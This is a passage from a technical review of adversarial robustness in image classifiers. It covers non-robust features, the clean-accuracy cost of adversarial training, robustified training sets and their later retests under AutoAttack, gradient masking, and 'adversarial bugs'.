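$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L_C(x', t).$$

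A new network then learned from the pairs $(x_{\mathrm{adv}}, t)$. In the random version of this training set, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$, $t$ is drawn uniformly from all the classes. In the fixed version, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, all images from a given class get the same $t$, which is always a different class.

| Test accuracy after training on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
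| The original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broad categories such as dog, bird and fish. Under the fixed rule, robust features point to the wrong class, so the non-robust features must have outweighed them on the 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly.

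These results don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose without its non-robust features, because that depends on how much those features overlap with the robust ones. In the toy problem, the weak coordinates alone reach 99.87% accuracy but add only five points to the strong coordinate's accuracy. If they were right only when the strong coordinate was right, removing them would not reduce accuracy.

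### The cost in medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) measured both quantities on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. For each dataset, the researchers trained one network in the standard way. They took the images it classified correctly, perturbed them towards random classes using 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, and trained a second network on the relabelled images. A third network, trained adversarially, served as a classifier that relies mainly on robust features. All scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy of each class so that common classes don't dominate.

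Non-robust features alone gave 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on the other three datasets was also well above chance. The study used only random targets, so traces of robust features may have raised these scores slightly.

Using mainly robust features instead of all features lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. Across all five datasets, the loss ranged from about 2 to 12 percentage points. In return, the adversarially trained networks kept most of their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the accuracy of the other networks fell to essentially zero.

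| Dataset | Type of image | Robust network, clean | Robust network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

The robust network was more accurate than the standard one on images with non-adversarial defects such as noise, blur and altered contrast, on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. It scored 45.78% against 24.89% on PathMNIST, and 60.90% against 27.72% on OctMNIST. However, the researchers did not train the standard networks on such defects, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also did not test images from other hospitals or scanners.

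### The cost on standard benchmarks

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of published robust models with that of standard models. The fairest comparison uses only robust models whose architecture also has a published result for a standard model.

| Dataset and budget | Models compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 9 | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 41 | 7.92 points |
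| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 10 | 13.96 points |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes, and robust features may not separate that many as well. The averages include many old models, and clean accuracy has improved since. The standard figures also come from different training recipes, and some of the robust models used extra data, so the table only approximates the accuracy lost by giving up non-robust features.

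Clean accuracy falls further as the perturbations allowed in training get larger. In a 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment, Tsipras and colleagues got 92.20% clean accuracy with standard training. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.64% with perturbations of up to 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Training on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

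Training on a robustified dataset or filtering the input can cost more than this, because both may also destroy robust features.

### Is the loss inevitable?

The toy problem proves that a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. The proof depends on the strong coordinate being wrong 5% of the time. If that coordinate were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak ones without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. Photographs may be like this, since people recognise objects without using such fragile patterns. Tsipras and colleagues reply that, even so, today's networks may need non-robust features to reach their best accuracy.

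Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They found that images from different classes in these datasets lie too far apart for small perturbations to bring them together, so a classifier whose output changes slowly enough around each image could be both accurate and robust. On this view, accuracy is lost because training methods either fail to produce such a classifier or generalise poorly to new images. Combining robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved generalisation.

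But separation in a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample of 50,000 examples from the toy problem would be separated too. With 10,000 noisy coordinates, even the closest two examples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, while the attacker can change each coordinate by only 0.06. The trade-off is still unavoidable in the toy problem, because it concerns accuracy on new examples, and the attack makes a new example from one class look like an ordinary example from the other.

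Some vulnerabilities do seem to be free to fix. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analysed linear classifiers with very many inputs and training examples. They split the error under attack into two parts:

$$E_{\mathrm{adv}} = E_{\mathrm{gen}} + E_{\mathrm{bnd}} .$$

$E_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the error on clean inputs, and $E_{\mathrm{bnd}}$ is the share of inputs the classifier gets right until an attacker changes them. When the attack works mainly along directions unrelated to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes $E_{\mathrm{bnd}}$ without hurting clean accuracy. If the attack instead works along directions that determine the label, more protection lowers $E_{\mathrm{bnd}}$ but raises $E_{\mathrm{gen}}$, and beyond some point the total error under attack also rises.

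Useful non-robust features predict the label, so removing them lowers accuracy. The "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues describe don't rely on such features, so fixing them may reduce accuracy less.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) compares the boundary with the best clean accuracy to the one with the best accuracy under attack, for two classes and classifiers that can take any shape. It proves that, under its assumptions, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the first boundary is smooth. The classes are almost equally likely close to the first boundary, so moving it a little should reduce accuracy only slightly.

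Morris and colleagues contrast this with the result of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues describe that result as applying to linear classifiers, but its 19-to-1 bound applies to every classifier. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. The strong coordinate in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues is always either 1 or $-1$, whereas the theorem of Morris and colleagues requires the data to have a continuous density.

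The new theorem also gives little practical guidance for photographs. It bounds a distance rather than a loss of accuracy, and its constants can grow with the number of pixels. For images with $d$ colour values, the version for finite training sets requires at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which is a number with about 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

So nobody has proved that photographs force a loss, but the benchmark results show that current methods nearly always incur one.

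### Does adversarial training drop only non-robust features?

Part of the loss would be avoidable if adversarial training also discarded robust features. In the toy experiment from *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, mentioned earlier, a model had to reproduce 100 input features using only 20 hidden dimensions. Thirty features, with values up to 6, counted as robust, and the other 70, with values up to 0.2, counted as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped all 70 non-robust features and no robust ones at each of the four levels of sparsity tested, where sparsity is the chance that a feature is zero.

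This selectivity is perfect, but the test was easy because the attack's $\ell_2$ budget works out to roughly 1, enough to overwhelm a feature that never exceeds 0.2. The model also reproduced its input instead of assigning a label, so the experiment can't measure how much the dropped features contributed to classification accuracy. It is unclear whether adversarial training is as selective on real images.

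### Keeping some of the non-robust features

Another way to reduce the accuracy loss is to keep useful non-robust features. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) limits the perturbations used in training so that they don't alter the features important to the classification, such as those of the object rather than the background. The network can then learn these features even if they are non-robust. According to the title, this improves both clean and robust accuracy, but a real attacker can still perturb the protected features.

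Other methods add a small module inside an adversarially trained network. Two of these, CAS and CIFS, suppress the channels that seem to carry non-robust features. FSR and FTA2C try to correct those features and keep what is useful in them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, introduced a module called A3 that weakens channels by varying amounts, and compared it with the others. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for a small network, ResNet-18:

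| Module | Treatment of non-robust features | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 44.28% |
| CAS | Suppresses them | 82.45% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | Suppresses them | 80.62% | 43.65% |
| FSR | Corrects them | 82.78% | 45.92% |
| FTA2C | Corrects them | 82.35% | 45.42% |
| A3 | Weakens them | 84.37% | 47.28% |

Suppressing the features lowered both clean and robust accuracy, while correcting or weakening them improved robust accuracy. None of these modules recovered any of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. A3 beat the plain network by 9.54 points under twenty-step PGD, but by only 3.00 under AutoAttack. A3 may therefore make the gradients less useful to an attacker, and Gonçalves and colleagues' PGD figures probably overstate the improvement.

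Their own test of suppression inside A3 gave a closer result. Setting the selected channels to zero gave 85.04% clean accuracy and 46.55% under AutoAttack. Weakening channels by varying amounts instead gave 0.73 points more robust accuracy and 0.67 points less clean accuracy.

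## Building a training set from a robust model's features

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rewrite the training images, so that standard training on them would produce a robust network. In the 2019 tests, the new network was more robust than an ordinary one, but far less robust than the network used to make the images. Tests since 2022 have found almost no robustness in networks trained this way at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

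### The procedure

The aim is a new data distribution, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R$, in which the features that a robust network $C$ uses predict the label as well as before and no other feature predicts it at all. Write $U_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$ for the usefulness of a feature $f$ on the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $F_C$ for the set of features that $C$ uses. The condition is then

$$U_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R}(f)=U_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\ \text{ for every } f \text{ in } F_C, \qquad U_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R}(f)=0\ \text{ for every other } f .$$

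Nobody can check this for every possible feature, so the procedure only approximates it:

1. Train a network $C$ adversarially. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, seven PGD steps per update and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
2. Remove the last layer. What remains is a map $g$ from an image to the values in the network's penultimate layer.
3. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its label.
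4. Starting from $x_0$, search for an image $x_r$ that produces the same penultimate values as $x$:
$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$
5. Store $x_r$ with the label $y$.
6. Train a new network on these pairs in the standard way, and test it on the original test images.

The search in step 4 is gradient descent on the pixels. Each of its 1,000 steps moves the image a distance of 0.1 in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest, then clips every colour value to the valid range from 0 to 1. The total change has no limit. The finished images look like $x$ rather than $x_0$.

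Matching the penultimate layer copies everything the robust network uses to score the classes. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the penultimate values, so if $g(x_r)=g(x)$, the network gives both images identical scores. The images can still differ because $g$ discards much of the information in an image, ideally including the non-robust features.

The starting image determines what fills the discarded part. Starting from $x$ itself would achieve nothing, since the distance would already be zero and $x_r$ would keep every non-robust feature of $x$. Another image of the same class would bring in its own non-robust features, which predict the same label. A random start avoids both problems. In the two-class setting, suppose the search leaves some feature $f$ outside $F_C$ untouched, so that $f(x_r)=f(x_0)$. Because $x_0$ is independent of $y$ and $f$ has mean zero,

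$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x_r)\right]=\mathbb{E}[y]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_0)\right]=0 .$$

The feature is still in the images, but it no longer predicts the label, so standard training has no reason to use it.

Ilyas and colleagues state that they assume the search leaves such features untouched. This assumption is least plausible for non-robust features, which the procedure is meant to neutralise, because a tiny change can reverse them and the search changes $x_0$ enough to make it look like a different object. The search also tends to make similar changes to images that receive the same label, so any faint pattern it leaves behind may predict that label.

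### The control and the original results

The robustness gained from this training set comes from the robust network's features, not from the thousand steps of editing alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The resulting images mostly look like $x_0$, so they seem mislabelled to a person. A network trained on them did well on clean test images but had almost no robustness.

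They also built both sets from random noise instead of random images, with 10,000 search steps. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set under PGD with two $\ell_2$ budgets.

| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
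| Standard training, robustified set from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, robustified set from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard training, control set from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard training, control set from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robustified set made from images had 58% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack at the smaller perturbation budget and 31% at the larger one. Its clean accuracy was also about five points lower.

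The images do not simply encode the robust network's weights, because the results carried over to other architectures, for which those weights would be useless.

They then attacked the new network harder, running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, trying 1,000 steps with a loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes, and searching over step sizes for each attack. Accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at 48.27% with both losses. These attacks all use gradients, and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

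To find out why the new network lost robustness, they also attacked it on robustified images. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on the ordinary test set. About half of the drop is therefore an ordinary failure to generalise to new images, and the rest comes from the difference between robustified and natural images.

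### What it costs to build the set

Building the training set requires first training a robust network, which takes about eight times as much computation as standard training. The search then computes 1,000 gradients for each of the 50,000 images. This is roughly as much work as 1,000 passes through the training set, while a standard training run might make 200.

On these assumptions, adversarial training takes as much compute as 1,600 standard passes, and the search adds 1,000. Each later user saves 1,400, so the set would save compute overall from the second user onward, if it gave the same robustness as adversarial training. Starting the search from noise takes ten times as much compute.

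Anyone who needs only one robust classifier is better off keeping the network from step 1. The training set is useful for someone who wants to train many architectures or to study how training data contributes to robustness, which was the purpose in 2019.

### The retest at 8/255

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) made robust training sets with their own method, adv-KIP. Networks trained on those sets withstood PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack, so Tsilivis et al. checked whether the robustified dataset had the same problem. They built a new version of it with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, then trained four other architectures on the resulting 50,000 images. For comparison, they also adversarially trained the same architectures on ordinary images. All robust accuracies in the table are for a budget of 8/255.

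| Architecture | Clean, robustified set | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

The simple CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, seemed to lose only six points under PGD. By that measure, it was far more robust than the same architecture after adversarial training, which scored 31.49%. But the simple CNN misclassified every image under AutoAttack. The ResNet20 was hardly robust even under PGD, so PGD is sometimes enough to reveal the failure.

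The retest used a much larger budget than the original tests. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is enough to change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255, and a budget of 0.25 by half as much. Ilyas and colleagues had not tested their networks anywhere near 8/255. The retest shows that their result does not extend to the standard benchmark, but it does not settle whether the result holds at the budgets they used.

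### How a training set can mask gradients

Tsilivis and colleagues trace the gradient masking to the training data. The classifiers were ordinary networks, whereas masking usually comes from something in the classifier, such as a rounding step or a random filter.

When the parts of AutoAttack were run separately, Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left the simple CNN with 52.18% accuracy. Auto-PGD with its other loss, which ignores the overall scale of the class scores, reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to less than 0.1%. On all four architectures, each of the three attacks that avoid cross-entropy reduced accuracy to less than 5%. So an attacker can still use the network's gradients by computing them through a loss other than cross-entropy.

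Overconfidence can produce exactly this pattern, as a two-class example shows. Let $m(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, and multiply all scores by a factor $c$. The factor changes no prediction and removes no adversarial example. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-c\,m(x)})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\,\frac{c}{1+e^{\,c\,m(x)}}\;\nabla_x m(x) .$$

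Increasing $c$ from 1 to 10 reduces the fraction from about 0.12 to 0.00000002 for a correctly classified image with $m=2$, and raises it from 0.88 to 10 for a misclassified image with $m=-2$. As the scores grow, the gradient therefore approaches zero on images the network classifies correctly and becomes very large on those it misclassifies.

PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient would not matter in exact arithmetic, but it does matter once computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once $c\,m$ exceeds about 17, which already distorts the gradient. Once $c\,m$ is a little over 100, the other probability rounds to exactly 0, and the gradient gives PGD no direction to step in. The exploding gradients on the other images don't help the attacker, because the classifier already gets those images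 wrong.

A loss that divides by the scale of the scores avoids the problem. In its basic version, as Tsilivis and colleagues give it, AutoAttack's second loss is

$$\frac{s_{\text{rival}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}} .$$

The numerator is the score of the highest-scoring incorrect class minus that of the correct class. The denominator is the largest score minus the third-largest, so multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the ratio.

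Measurements during training fit this account. Tsilivis and colleagues tracked the loss and the size of its gradient separately for test images that the simple CNN classified correctly and incorrectly. Both quantities shrank towards zero on the correct images and grew on the incorrect ones. The trained network was extremely confident on nearly every test image, including the many it got wrong. With adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on all images together, and the network was less confident than it was accurate.

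The timing also suggests overconfidence. With the adv-KIP set, accuracy under PGD started to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, after the training loss had reached zero, and the curves for the robustified set looked much the same. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can reduce its loss further by scaling up its scores. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 passes and chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best accuracy under PGD. That choice would favour networks with masked gradients, so the training procedure may have contributed to the masking as much as the images did.

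PGD on the cross-entropy loss is not an adequate test of a robustified set. Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the robustification procedure to networks that label every pixel of an off-road scene as grass, track, sky and so on. They used PGD with cross-entropy throughout, so any robustness they measured could be due to gradient masking.

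### What remains at smaller budgets

Tsilivis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at smaller budgets, on their own $\ell_\infty$ set and on the set that Ilyas and colleagues published, which comes from a network trained under the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_2$ budgets of 64/255 and 128/255 are almost exactly the 0.25 and 0.5 used in the original tests.

| Architecture | Own set, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | Own set, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Published set, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | Published set, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Published set, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
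|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.02% | 4.91% | 0.09% | 10.42% | 0.47% |
| AlexNet | 0.98% | 5.98% | 1.21% | 8.11% | 0.62% |
| VGG11 | 3.92% | 19.85% | 4.65% | 26.33% | 6.94% |
| ResNet20 | 0.02% | 4.12% | 0.05% | 7.21% | 0.19% |

On the published set, the best network scored 26.33% and 6.94% at the two original perturbation budgets, compared with the 48.20% and 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Taken alone, these results suggest that most of the robustness originally reported was not real.

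But Ilyas and colleagues trained their networks with data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image on every pass, for example by mirroring or shifting it, while Tsilivis and colleagues did not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much augmentation matters in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built their own $\ell_2$ robustified set, trained a ResNet-18 on it for 50 passes with different augmentations, and tested every version with AutoAttack.

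| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Mirroring | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Shifting and cropping | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Mirroring, shifting and cropping | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| The same plus colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With ordinary augmentation, robust accuracy at the original budget of 0.5 is about 20%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. The results also show little sign of masking. In one comparison at 4/255, Li and colleagues found 14.35% robust accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. That gap is about two points, compared with more than fifty for the retest's simple CNN.

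In their original tests, Ilyas and colleagues also used a loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. This loss does not saturate when a network becomes overconfident, and their network's accuracy under it was still 48.27%. The kind of masking found in 2022 therefore cannot explain their result at a budget of 0.25.

The original measurement roughly holds for networks trained in the usual way, at the small budgets where it was made. Tsilivis and colleagues go too far when they call the claim shattered. They are right that it does not carry over to a budget of 8/255, and that changing the architecture or training recipe can eliminate even the modest robustness at 0.5. Nobody has fully separated the effects of augmentation, training length and architecture. Even without augmentation, Li and colleagues' network scored 8.24%, against 0.19% for the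 retest's ResNet20.

The surviving result is enough to support Ilyas and colleagues' argument. In their 2019 replies to critics, Engstrom and colleagues presented the robustified set as a counterexample to some researchers' claims that particular ingredients of standard training, such as the optimiser or the network design, cause adversarial examples. Training on the robustified set keeps all of those ingredients and still gives some robustness, so none of them makes a network vulnerable regardless of the data. The introduction to the same exchange, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues' *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), says only that the trained networks "seem to inherit non-trivial robustness". The remaining robustness, twenty per cent at a small budget, is non-trivial but too low to be a useful defense.

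### Adversarial bugs

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment at larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets and asked why so little of the robustness carries over. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
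| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard training on the robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Standard training on the control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At 3/255, a network trained on the robustified set is much more accurate than one trained on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy falls to 2.0%, the same as with the control set built from a standard network, while adversarial training keeps 61.6%. Plain PGD is enough to show this collapse because there is no gradient masking to overcome. The other figures may be too high, because the attack aimed at one specific wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with a similar recipe, scored 45.8% under twenty steps of ordinary untargeted PGD.

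One possible explanation is that the robustified set does remove the non-robust features but leaves another weakness open. Nakkiran had shown in 2019 that such a weakness exists. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, to keep giving the right answer. With $f$ for the network under attack, $f_i$ for the others, $t$ for the target class and $y$ for the true one, each step moves the image in the direction

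$$-\left(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\right]\right).$$

At 8/255 the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of the results also fooled a newly trained network into choosing the same target class. Ordinary PGD had a similar success rate, but 52.1% of its perturbations transferred. Crawford and colleagues call the first attack's results *adversarial bugs*, which are adversarial examples that exploit a flaw in one set of weights and neither add nor remove a feature that predicts the label.

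To tell the two kinds apart, they train four extra copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' predictions. If a perturbation changes a real feature of the data, the copies should react to it too. If it exploits a bug, they should barely notice. With $\tilde f$ for the average prediction, the measure is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\right)}{\rho_{y_{\mathrm{src}},\,y_{\mathrm{adv}}}} .$$

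The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions for the original and perturbed images. This distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The denominator is the average distance between the predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' predictions as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would, while a ratio near 0 indicates a bug.

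Two checks support this reading. Networks trained on images perturbed with bugs, and relabelled to match those perturbations, learned almost nothing about the real classes. Their accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with targets set by a fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD perturbations. Bugs also rarely survived the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, the network still assigned 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples to the intended class, but it did so for 3.9% of the bugs and classified 85.7% of them correctly.

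Bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also assumes that separately trained copies learn much the same features. If all the copies shared a flaw unrelated to the labels, the measure would count it as a feature.

Bugs also have a different remedy. The loss around them forms narrow pits, whereas around other adversarial examples it is about as smooth as around natural images. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly:

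$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\varepsilon\|<r} L(w+\varepsilon,x,y)\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a change to the weights, limited in size by $r$, rather than the attacker's budget. Among successful attacks at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, SAM cut the share with a measure below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It also raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. The average $\ell_\infty$ change needed to alter the features themselves stayed at 0.013 (about 3/255) with SAM, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051 (about 13/255).

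### Why the non-robust features come back

At 8/255, where the gap to adversarial training is about 60 points, the great majority of successful attacks on networks trained on the robustified set changed features that the extra copies had also learned. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks had a measure below 0.10, compared with 36.6% for the adversarially trained network. Bugs are therefore too few to explain the robustified set's failure, and Crawford and colleagues conclude that the set still contains useful non-robust features.

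They tested this by repeating the procedure with the network trained on the robustified set in place of the robust network. If that network used only robust features, the new images should look like the pictures whose labels they carry. Most looked like their starting images instead, as in the control set, which suggests that the robust features had largely disappeared after one round of copying. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the measurements.

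The results were similar for a smaller network, ResNet-18, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 4.0% with standard training, 12.7% with the robustified set and 63.2% with adversarial training. SAM on the original images reached 8.3%, which is about half of the robustified set's small gain over standard training, without requiring a robust network.

Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. A network may recognise a wing by combining many faint patterns in a way that no small perturbation can disrupt. When the search adds a wing to an image, it also adds these patterns, and a new network can learn to rely on a few of them instead of the stable combination.

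A more basic difficulty is that a training set fixes a feature's value only on the images it contains, whereas robustness depends on the feature's value on perturbed images, which are not in the set. Suppose that one input is always $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A classifier that checks whether the input is above 0 gives the same predictions after any change smaller than 1. A classifier that checks whether it is above 0.99 makes the same predictions on every training example, but a change of 0.02 is enough to make it misclassify the first class. Editing the examples cannot rule out the second classifier as long as this input stays at $1$ and $-1$. Adversarial training rules it out by adding perturbed inputs.

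Nakkiran gives an example where standard training produces a fragile classifier. The task is to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little random noise on each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $1$, a simple linear classifier withstands any change up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The task has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. Even a training set with all non-robust features removed would therefore need a suitable training method to produce a robust network.

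Li and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from the same gap that data is not the only source of vulnerability and that a defense must also change how the model is trained. Crawford and colleagues object that the gap only shows how badly this procedure copies robust features into a dataset. Crawford and colleagues' own figures are consistent with both views. At a budget of 3/255, 40.3% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robustified set had a measure below 0.10, so bugs matter at small budgets, and cleaner data alone might not remove them. At 8/255, the leftover non-robust features are the main problem.

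### Training without labels

Li and colleagues also tried the robustified set with self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels and a linear classifier then learns to predict the classes from the network's features. They trained networks in three ways, by having them match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. The CIFAR-10 set remained useful for ordinary classification. Across these three methods and supervised learning, clean accuracy was at least 79% of what the original images gave. For a set of non-robust features taken from a supervised network, the lowest figure was 31%.

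Networks trained on these sets were not robust. On a set built from an $\ell_\infty$-robust supervised network, supervised training gave 3.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the worst of the four methods gave 0.23%. On a set built from a robust network trained without labels, supervised training gave only 2.21%.

Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts and not "real" features because they perform poorly outside supervised learning. This is partly a dispute about definitions, since Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label, and non-robust features do so for supervised classifiers, the usual targets of attack. Each training method also seems to have its own non-robust features, which matters more in practice. When Li and colleagues extracted these features from a network trained to match altered copies of an image, a new network trained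 on them by the same method reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%. A training set cleaned using a network trained one way may therefore still contain non-robust features that a network trained another way would learn.

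## Optimising, projecting or pruning the training data

A training set can also be changed without copying a robust network's features. One approach adjusts the pixel values of the training images until a classifier trained on them resists attack. Simpler approaches follow a fixed rule, such as deleting confusing images or discarding the directions in which images vary least.

### adv-KIP: optimising the images themselves

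Adversarial training searches for network weights that do well under attack. In 2022, Tsilivis and colleagues searched for training data instead:

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f(x+\delta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $f(\cdot\,;\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ is the classifier trained on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$. To improve a training image, the method has to compute how a small change to the image would alter the trained classifier. For a neural network, that means tracing the effect of the change through thousands of training steps.

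adv-KIP avoids this by replacing the network with kernel regression, which has a formula for the finished classifier. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two images are. If the training images are $X_S$ and their labels are $Y_S$, the prediction for an image $x$ is

$$\hat f(x)=K_{xS}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S .$$

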